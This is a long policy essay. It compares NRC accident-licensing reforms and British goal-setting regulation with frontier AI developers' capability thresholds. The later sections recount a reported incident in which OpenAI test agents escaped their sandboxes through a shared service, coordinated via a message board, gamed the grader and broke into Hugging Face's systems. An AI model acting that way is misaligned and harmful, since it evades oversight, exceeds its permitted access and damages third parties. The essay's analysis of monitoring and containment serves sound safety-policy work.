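The evidence for the change is fairly good. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) finds no documented case of a complete rupture of this kind from any of the causes it examined, though it says the effects of long-term ageing and of earthquakes at particular sites need further study. A record of 20,000 reactor-years without a rupture would give an upper bound on its frequency of about 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year, still above the threshold in DG-1454, so the rest of the case has to come from engineering. Inspectors check the welds, and tough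 steel pipes usually leak before they break, which gives operators time to notice a crack and shut the reactor down.

The NRC's reason for reviving the draft has more to do with fuel, which owners want to keep in the reactor for longer. In 2006, researchers at the Halden reactor in Norway simulated a loss of coolant with a piece of very heavily used fuel. The cladding burst and a large amount of fuel fell out, and more than 40 percent of the fuel had turned nearly to powder. Nobody fully understands how such debris would affect core cooling. If owners can analyse the largest breaks realistically, they will calculate lower temperatures and fewer burst rods, and the NRC expects this to "eliminate or greatly reduce" the calculated amount of escaped fuel.

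A critic could say that the NRC learned the accident would be worse than expected and responded by moving it to an easier category. The NRC can answer that older fuel doesn't make pipes break more often, and that the option is stricter in one respect. Owners who adopt section 50.46a would have to account for NRC research since 1997, which found that the existing limits of 2,200°F and 17 percent oxidation may not always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. Owners who stay with the 1974 rule would not, although the NRC would continue to check the safety of their plants every year.

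### Other alternatives to fixed limits

Another new provision would let an applicant replace almost any fixed limit in Parts 50 and 52, such as a temperature, pressure or dose, with a criterion of its own. At present, the applicant needs an exemption to do this and must show special circumstances to get one. The new provision would drop that condition but set a higher safety standard. An exemption must not create undue risk, whereas the NRC says an alternative criterion would have to provide the same level of safety as the original. The agency would keep a record of approved alternatives for later applicants to use.

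Applicants could also depart from the General Design Criteria if they gave reasons in the application. Criterion 28 would no longer require every designer to analyse the ejection or dropping of a control rod. A designer could instead propose a different accident that tests control of the chain reaction, which makes sense for a reactor whose rods can't be ejected.

### The Advisory Committee's review

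The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which in 1960 had warned the AEC against official accident figures, discussed the proposal in July 2026 after six months of closed meetings with NRC staff. In its letter of 24 July, the committee supported the proposal "at a high level" and called the approach to thresholds viable. It also agreed that older rules have sometimes led to excessive conservatism.

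The committee would like limits on consequences as well as frequencies. For example, two events could each have a frequency of 5 in 100,000, but one would give a person at the site boundary 1 rem and the other 300 rem. DG-1454 puts both in the same category. On the NEI 18-04 graph, the limit at that frequency is about 40 rem, so the first event passes and the second fails. An NRC reviewer using DG-1454 could still object to the second event, because the applicant has to justify its safety margins, but the reviewer would have no numerical limit in the guide to cite.

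The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also found that the new definitions clash with existing ones. For example:

| | NEI 18-04 | DG-1454 |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst sorts | Accident sequences | Initiating events |
| Something expected once in 20 years | Anticipated occurrence | Design-basis event |
| Lower limit for beyond-design-basis events | 5 in 10 million per year | 1 in a million per year |

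Part 50 would still not define "design-basis accident", so a reader could not tell how it differed from a design-basis event. Two engineers might use the term for different accidents and both be right. The ambiguity matters because these terms determine which equipment must meet the strictest quality requirements.

The committee's most serious concern is about defence in depth. According to DG-1454, any plant that complies with Part 50 or 52 inherently has enough. The committee accepts this for large water-cooled reactors, whose rules include special requirements for blackouts and failed shutdowns that the NRC added after decades of experience with that type of plant. A reactor with a new coolant and new safety systems might meet all those requirements and still have a weakness they don't cover. Designers who use NEI 18-04 have to assess defence in depth separately, and it appears to the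 committee that designers of other new reactors need to do the same.

It found a similar gap in a guide on choosing sites. The guide would relax the study of natural hazards for a reactor that would give a person at the site boundary less than 25 rem even with its safety equipment out of action. The dose calculation covers a loss of cooling, but it was unclear whether it must also cover a surge in the chain reaction with no shutdown. In some very small reactors, such a surge could be much worse than a loss of cooling.

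The committee noted that the draft guidance calls for "documentation and justification" of defence in depth and margins when owners approve their own changes, but gives few criteria for judging them. NRC staff currently make that judgement when they review an owner's request. The committee recommended that inspectors look closely at the first changes made under the new provision. It also warned that the breadth and speed of the exercise could have produced contradictions, and asked staff to look for them during the comment period.

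### Britain's goal-setting regime

Britain has regulated by goals for decades. The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches the same 36 conditions to every site licence, and many of them require only that the operator make "adequate arrangements" for activities such as training or maintenance. The operator writes a safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe, and the regulator decides whether it is convincing. The law requires the operator to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

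In the United States, the regulator has to show that a measure's benefit justifies its cost. In Britain, the operator has to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At the invented plant, the incomplete risk assessment valued a $5 million measure at about $0.9 million, so it failed the American test. British guidance has suggested a threshold for gross disproportion of about two times the benefit where the risk to the public is low, and as much as ten times where it is high. Here the cost is nearly six times the benefit, so a British operator might have to pay for the measure, even though neither the operator nor the regulator had thought of the flood.

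British inspectors' published principles also set numerical thresholds. An operator can leave a fault inside the plant out of the design-basis analysis if it starts less than about once in 100,000 years, a tenth of the frequency in the American proposal. The valve failure, at 3 in 100,000 a year, would be design-basis in Britain regardless of its upper bound. For natural hazards, the British threshold is once in 10,000 years. The figures are guidance for inspectors, and an operator who meets them must still ask whether it could reasonably do more.

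This arrangement makes it harder for an operator to treat the list as the whole of its duty. It also makes the final design hard to predict, and the regulator needs enough skilled staff to judge each argument. EDF attributes some 7,000 design changes at Hinkley Point C, a British version of a French reactor, to British requirements. In 2025 a government taskforce under the economist John Fingleton concluded that Britain's system had become too complicated and too risk-averse. British reformers have much the same complaint about needless caution as American reformers, who blame it on fixed lists and limits, although Britain has far fewer of these.

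On the day the NRC proposed more flexible accident rules, it also proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", which is similar to the British duty. Power Magazine reports that explicit numerical limits would replace the requirement, because officials thought the open-ended goal had led to excessive caution at very low doses. Both changes would ease rules that owners find too demanding, one by giving them more discretion and the other by setting firmer numbers.

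### The argument for reform

Nieh says that the July proposal would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", and he calls the present system of exemptions inefficient, unpredictable and unclear. The argument is strongest for new kinds of reactor. Their designers must either analyse accidents that can't happen or ask permission, one rule at a time, to leave them out. The old list also doesn't help them identify the accidents that could happen. A method that starts from the design itself should reduce the unnecessary work and better identify the possible accidents.

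Fixed requirements have also wasted effort at water-cooled plants. The owner of Vogtle Units 3 and 4 needed nearly 200 licence amendments during construction, some for changes with little or no bearing on safety. The NRC gives the example of edits to a bibliography, which needed approval because the whole document had protected status.

Excessive caution can do some harm. Criterion 19 limits the calculated dose in the control room during an accident to 5 rem. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and to stay within the limit owners may have to repair small leaks and replace filters more often than safety requires. This work exposes workers to radiation in order to reduce a hypothetical dose. The NRC proposes to raise the limit to 10 rem, or up to 25 with justification. Some pessimistic assumptions may still be worthwhile, because the margin also covers analysts' errors, but defenders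 of the old rules tend to overlook the radiation workers receive as a result.

Nieh also stresses that most of the new methods are optional. A company does not have to change the licensing basis of a working plant, and it can choose the route that suits its design.

### The argument against

Designers can choose which set of rules to follow, and they also pay to meet the resulting requirements. The accident that is least convenient for a designer may be design-basis under one set of rules and beyond design basis under another. Analysts have similar freedom within an assessment, because they choose how to divide events, which data to pool and which experts to ask. Even honest analysts could push the estimates downwards over many events, because one who gets 1.1 in 10,000 will probably look again for an overcautious assumption, while one who gets 0.9 in 10,000 may see no reason to.

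Data are scarcest for the reactors that the reforms are meant to help. A separate rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 partly addresses this by letting applicants use test results from demonstration reactors run for the Departments of Energy and War. According to an NRC release, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Demonstrations are useful for checking physical models and finding early faults, but they provide too little operating time to show that an accident is rare. If ten demonstration reactors ran for five years without a particular accident, the upper bound on its frequency would still be 6 in 100 per year, which is 600 times the design-basis threshold.

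Defenders of risk-informed rules can reply that the old list left events out without giving any frequency that a reviewer could challenge. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards says that decades of peer review have improved the risk assessments of existing plants enough to ease most doubts about their quality. A new design has no such history, so much depends on how hard the NRC's reviewers question its risk assessment.

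Critics therefore worry about the executive order as well as the thresholds. The order told an independent regulator to revise nearly all its rules in 18 months, with faster licensing as a stated aim. In June 2025, a few weeks after signing it, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the agency's five commissioners. The agency is also reducing its checks on operating plants. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that recent changes to the inspection programme cut resources for safety inspections by about 38 percent and for security inspections by half.

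Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, reports that the NRC has issued a rule ending the Advisory Committee's mandatory review of licence renewals, 85 of them by his count. Renewals are more routine than new designs, but his headline refers to a cut to the legal minimum, which may cover more than renewals. Independent review matters more when applicants choose which accidents to analyse than when they all work from the same list, yet the NRC is cutting back some of that review as it moves to flexible rules.

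The committee's suggestions would answer several of these objections with only a modest added burden, and without requiring the NRC to return to Chapter 15. With a limit on consequences, it would matter less which side of a threshold an event fell on. A separate assessment of defence in depth would give designers of new reactors a reason to look beyond the events they had counted.

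## What this experience supports for AI capability thresholds

A company that designs a new kind of reactor may soon have more say over which accidents it analyses, but the NRC will still review its choices. The companies that develop the most capable AI models write their own lists of dangers and mostly judge for themselves whether they have dealt with them. Each company publishes a framework that sets out what the company will do when a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability defined in advance, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

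*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers with such policies. Laws in California, New York and the European Union build on these policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Neither Google DeepMind's nor Anthropic's framework mentions nuclear licensing, so the parallels below are inferences from two separate histories.

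### Three developers' lists

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour; and AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control. In each area, staff identify the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then define the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one. They call this a critical capability level and test how close each model is to it. When a model reaches one, the company has to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. Before releasing the model, staff must also write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

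OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive work and could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers AI that can replace, or dramatically speed up, leading research teams. For each threshold, Anthropic describes its own plans in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its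 own, because it fears that a developer who paused would fall behind less careful ones.

All three companies have changed their lists:

| Company | Added | Dropped or downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Models that deceive their developers (2025), harmful manipulation (2025), lower "tracked" levels (2026) | Autonomy as a separate area |
| OpenAI | "Research categories" that it studies without thresholds (2025) | Persuasion, now under other policies; nuclear and radiological weapons, now a research category |
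| Anthropic | AI that advances AI research (2024), help for state weapons programmes of moderate means (2025) | AI that copies itself and survives unaided, which became a prompt for further tests (2024) |

Anthropic says it chose self-copying as a threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It says it downgraded the threshold in 2024 because it had decided that self-copying at the level it had set did not call for stricter safeguards.

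The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI puts a danger on its main list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A danger that nobody can measure therefore stays off the list, however severe it is. NRC staff reasoned similarly in 2000, when they advised against a safety goal for land contamination because their tools for predicting it were too weak.

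### Looking for dangers that are not on the list

The companies do more about unlisted dangers than the early nuclear regulators did. Google DeepMind's staff keep looking for further areas of severe risk and review the framework at least once a year. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain how it chose the threats it assessed. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included a process for finding unknown kinds of risk. OpenAI's current research categories include models that deliberately underperform in tests, copy themselves, undermine safeguards, or act on their own for long periods.

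The European Union goes further. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks their models could create. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they have to work from broad types of harm, including harm to public health, public security and fundamental rights. They must then analyse the risks and apply safeguards, repeating the cycle until every risk they have identified is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

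A risk found in this search therefore gets the same treatment as a named one. The closest nuclear equivalent is the NRC's 1988 request that every owner look for unusual weaknesses in its own plant. The two approaches have a similar flaw, since a developer that searches badly, or doesn't want to find anything, will have few risks to put through the cycle.

### How far the comparison holds

Both fields drew up their lists before they had much evidence. The AEC's reviewers had little operating experience in the 1950s, and AI developers are trying to prevent catastrophes that have not happened. But the nuclear list consists of accidents, while the AI lists consist of abilities. A reactor designer must assume that a pipe breaks, however unlikely that is, and show that the plant survives. An AI developer does not have to apply the safeguards tied to a threshold if it shows that its model has not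 reached that threshold.

AI safeguards therefore depend heavily on the capability test. A reactor still has its emergency pumps if engineers underestimate how often pipes break, but a developer that underestimates its model's capabilities may run it without the safeguards it needs.

Both fields also tie safeguards to the list, but AI developers do so more loosely. Anthropic's earlier policies specified controls for each level, but the company found such lists "overly rigid" for future models and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. Google DeepMind may decide on particular safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold. When judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider that other companies' models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. This makes some sense for information, because protecting it achieves little if anyone can get it elsewhere.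 But the NRC would not relax one plant's requirements because a neighboring plant was less safe. If every AI developer relaxed its safeguards because a competitor's were weaker, they would all fall to the level of the least careful developer.

It is harder to show that unlisted dangers get less attention. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model below all the thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", but the company also has safety practices outside the framework, and there are no public figures on how developers divide their effort. An accident in July 2026 provides a better test of the claim.

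### The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents, which means that they could run programs and use tools without a person directing each step. Each agent was supposed to work alone inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. The company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, because it wanted to know what they could do. (The Chernobyl accident also happened during a test, for which the operators had switched off some of the reactor's protection.)

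All the sandboxes could reach one shared service, from which agents installed software. The agents used it to leave each other messages and then to get onto the internet, where they went looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
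| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the shared service, and security staff open an investigation |
| 8 July | With the service rebuilt and tests running again, agents set up a new message board and get back online |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
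| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to their part in the Hugging Face breach |

OpenAI had considered the danger of cyber attacks, which were on its list. But the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and at the High level the company's framework required safeguards before release. Only the Critical level would have required them during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first placed a model at that level on 1 September, when it did so for a later model called Astra.

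It is debatable whether the July model belonged there too. OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that can discover new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. The agents in July found several such flaws at two companies without human guidance. An outside reviewer might have rated the model Critical, or might have decided that two companies were too few to count as "many".

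OpenAI aimed much of its monitoring at the work it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every training and test run in which models used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring this model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it. When safeguards depend on an estimate of a model's ability, an underestimate can leave the model without the safeguards it needs.

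OpenAI studied the kind of behaviour the agents showed, undermining safeguards, but had no threshold for it. However, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with AI laws, did cover unreleased models in some cases where they might circumvent oversight.

The other two companies' lists might not have done better. Google DeepMind's tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness" describes a model much like this one. But the safeguards for that level apply to release and high-risk internal use, "not further development", and it is unclear whether a test counts as use. Anthropic's table has no row for cyber attacks. Its sabotage threshold covers acts that irreversibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe, and breaking into Hugging Face to cheat on a test probably doesn't qualify.

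The gap was therefore in the stage of work that the thresholds covered. In the classification used earlier for the Fukushima tsunami, the danger was closest to *unconfirmed*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. The NRC had a similar problem in 1977, when a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse and nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island's operators.

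### Where AI differs from reactors

Nuclear analysts complain about having only ten core melts to study. AI developers have had no catastrophes from which to calculate a failure rate, but they do have a great deal of data on minor misbehaviour. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often agents had probed the limits of their environment during a training run, and found that the rate had risen as training went on. Turning such figures into the probability of a catastrophe would require a trustworthy model of how minor misbehaviour leads to catastrophe. Nuclear precursor studies have models of how minor events lead to core melts, but even those are disputed.

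Reactor engineers can also rely on physics. They can calculate decay heat a week after shutdown to within a few percent, and they know roughly when zirconium starts to react dangerously with steam. Nobody can calculate in the same way what a larger AI model will be able to do. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

AI also changes faster than nuclear plants do. A plant's design basis may stay in force for 40 years, while a leading AI model may have a successor within months. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. This speed helps developers, who can correct a mistake in the next model, whereas TEPCO could not easily raise six reactors by five metres.

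Unlike a pump, an AI model might behave differently because it is being inspected. Anthropic warns that its models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". The July agents spent a lot of effort reasoning about how OpenAI would grade them. Many already had the answer they needed, but had read online that the grader would also check how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this. A model that reasons about the grader to get a higher score could in principle do the same to get a lower one, and a low score on a dangerous-capability test lets a model avoid safeguards.

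Finally, the developer writes the list, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. The outside assessment *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest revision an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic requires outside review of a Risk Report only in certain cases, mainly when a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the company has cut important information from the public version. Fukushima gives some reason to worry about this arrangement. TEPCO, which would have had to pay for the defences, had the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate for almost three years before it told the regulator.

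Most of these differences make a fixed list of AI dangers less reliable than a fixed list of nuclear accidents. The exception is self-regulation. If the company that wants to release a model also judges its safety, flexible standards make it easier for the company to reach the conclusion it prefers.

### Containment and the ability to halt

Of all the nuclear remedies, FLEX applies best to AI because it let the NRC prepare for a loss of power without predicting its cause. A developer can likewise isolate a model and prepare to stop it without knowing what the model might do.

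OpenAI has moved in this direction since July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. Staff should get an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. In the most serious cases, they are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In July, the agents were back on the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it covers.

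OpenAI has also adopted something close to the single-failure criterion. It says it designs its network controls so that no single compromised service can give a model access to the internet. The July tests lacked this protection. The sandboxes were separate, but all depended on the same software service, much as Fukushima's air-cooled generators depended on switchgear in a flooded basement.

Common-cause failures are a bigger problem with AI agents than at a reactor, though. Unlike floodwater, the July agents searched for flaws and combined several to get through. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1 percent chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they work separately, the chance that at least one gets out is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the one that escapes can tell the others how, all 100 may get out.

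A regulator could borrow the FLEX order's method by telling developers to assume that a model has already escaped its sandbox and requiring them to show how soon they would notice and how they would stop it. Nobody would have to predict which flaw the model used. Developers would need to run drills, since NRC inspectors found in 2011 that some emergency pumps that plant owners had bought after 2002 would not run.

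This remedy can work only while the model is on the developer's own computers, because nobody can halt every copy once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Halting the model also does little against a user who asks a released model for help with a weapon, because the harm happens elsewhere and the user cannot unlearn the answer. To block such requests, the developer still needs a list of which ones are dangerous.

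### Scheduled reviews and margins

AI developers review their lists far more often than nuclear regulators do. France re-examines each reactor every ten years, while Google DeepMind reviews its framework every year and Anthropic publishes Risk Reports at least twice a year. But more frequent reviews are not always better. In 2024 Anthropic moved its full assessments from every three months to roughly every six because it found that its teams were spending their time running tests instead of improving them. The NRC gave a similar reason for refusing to require yearly FLEX drills.

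Even so, only 60 days passed between the first note on the message board and the agents' first attack from inside Hugging Face's servers. A review every six months would probably have missed the whole episode. AI developers therefore need reviews triggered by odd events as well as reviews on fixed dates. Google DeepMind allows for an early review if it has reason to doubt that its framework is adequate, and Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both require someone to recognise that an odd event matters, which OpenAI failed to do.

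The American flood studies show another way for reviews to fail. Owners produced new estimates for some 60 plants, but the NRC then made no general rule requiring them to act on the results. A Risk Report could fail the same way. Anthropic must say whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the company is meeting its own recommendations for the industry, but it has not committed to meeting them.

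Safety margins are harder to transfer from nuclear regulation to AI. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to catch models that might reach those levels before the next assessment. Anthropic once used a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training methods. It dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

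A fixed margin is awkward partly because it lasts for less time when progress speeds up. In an example that Anthropic uses, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If AI research doubled the pace of progress, compute would grow 81-fold a year and the buffer would last about five months. These figures don't show whether a dangerous ability would appear gradually over that sixfold range or all at once near the end.

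At Fukushima, it would have been more useful to find how high water had to rise to reach the switchgear. AI developers can do something similar by changing the conditions of a test until the model's behaviour changes abruptly. The July breach suggests which conditions to try. The agents mainly responsible were using extremely high reasoning effort. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents could also pool their discoveries. A test of one agent using moderate effort on solvable tasks might have shown nothing unusual.

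### A middle category

The NRC gave station blackouts their own rule, with less strict requirements than it set for pipe breaks. Google DeepMind's tracked levels, introduced in April 2026, work in much the same way. They cover harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches one needs safeguards and a risk assessment, but not the full safety case.

OpenAI's research categories look similar but carry much weaker duties, which are to study these dangers and develop tests for them. Blackouts were in roughly this position between 1980 and 1988, when the NRC knew they mattered but had not yet required most plant owners to act. OpenAI also stopped distinguishing low from medium risk in the revision that introduced these categories, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). This simplified the framework but left fewer risk levels at which safeguards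 could begin.

A middle category is useful only if placing a model in it triggers a duty. For a model that may be able to undermine safeguards, that duty could be as modest as monitoring every run in which the model uses tools. OpenAI adopted this monitoring for its stronger models after the breach, and it would have applied to the July tests.

### Acting on provisional evidence

TEPCO left its basements unprotected while it waited for better evidence, whereas OpenAI acted on a suspicion about Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyber attacks and began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. It applied its strictest security rules and kept a significant amount of work on hold until it could meet them. Confirmation came 25 days later. If the suspicion had been wrong, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of research on one model.

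Two of the frameworks build this into their definitions. Google DeepMind's stealth level applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies when sabotage is plausible, and Anthropic accepts a fairly simple safety argument at that stage. Both require the developer to have evidence before leaving a model without safeguards, which reverses TEPCO's insistence on evidence before adding them.

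A general rule could follow the remedy suggested for tsunamis. If staff find that a model has left its test environment and they cannot explain how, they would stop that kind of test, tell someone outside the team within days, and set a date for deciding whether to resume. In July OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and resumed testing within three days, before anyone had connected the outage with the messages seen in May. The main objection is that such a rule would delay research too often, because strange results are common in AI research and most turn out to be harmless. The rule would have to cover only events such as unauthorised internet access, which are rare enough to investigate and serious enough to justify the delay.

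### Frequency cut-offs

The NRC's draft guide DG-1454 sorts events by whether they start more or less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years. AI developers cannot use a cut-off like this. By the 3-divided-by-*N* rule, 300 advanced models released without a catastrophe would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 100 per model. Even this assumes the models are alike, but the concern is that each is more capable than the last.

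A probability cutoff for AI risks would also be easy to misuse. A developer could call any unwelcome danger too unlikely to consider, and nobody would have the data to disagree. Reactor designers may be tempted to do the same, but reviewers can check their figures against component tests and decades of operation. In AI, frequencies are more useful for tracking small failures. If models try to get around restrictions more often with each training run, staff have reason to investigate, whatever the true probability of disaster.

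### The case for fixed thresholds

Even crude fixed thresholds can be worth having, because outsiders can check them. A journalist or regulator can compare what a model did with the published definition of Critical and ask why the company classified it as it did. A general argument that the risk is acceptable is harder to challenge. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty with its own approach, noting that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

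A written threshold also helps staff who want to delay a release. By the time a model is ready, its developer has spent a great deal on it, and competitors may be about to release something similar. Staff can then point to a limit the company set before it knew the consequences of crossing it. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August, Astra's possible Critical rating and the breach, so it is impossible to say how much the threshold contributed by itself.

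Critics of hard commitments reply that a company will abandon them once they become too burdensome. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy, even though many people took it for a binding promise. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about such limits is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary thresholds, but a weaker one against thresholds that a government enforces on every developer, because no developer would fall behind the others by complying.

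Fixed wording at least makes changes visible. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research for the second time in four months. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow progress by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic's reason is that a steady pace is not the runaway acceleration the threshold is meant to detect. A sceptic might answer that those other factors could later change and stop offsetting the speedup. Readers can debate the revision because Anthropic publishes each version with a list of changes.

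In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different sort of fixed line in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A limit on overall ability would cover dangers that nobody has named, which a list of specific dangers cannot do. But developers would have to agree on how to measure overall ability, and a model below the limit could still be very good at one dangerous thing.

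The nuclear record suggests changing who may alter a developer's list of dangers. The backfit rule protects plant owners against new requirements, but it doesn't protect people living nearby when old ones are removed. AI regulators could do the reverse by letting developers add a danger at any time but requiring an outside body's agreement to remove one or loosen its definition. This would sometimes preserve thresholds that should be removed. Anthropic had decent reasons for downgrading self-copying in 2024, but under this rule it would have needed the outside body's agreement first.
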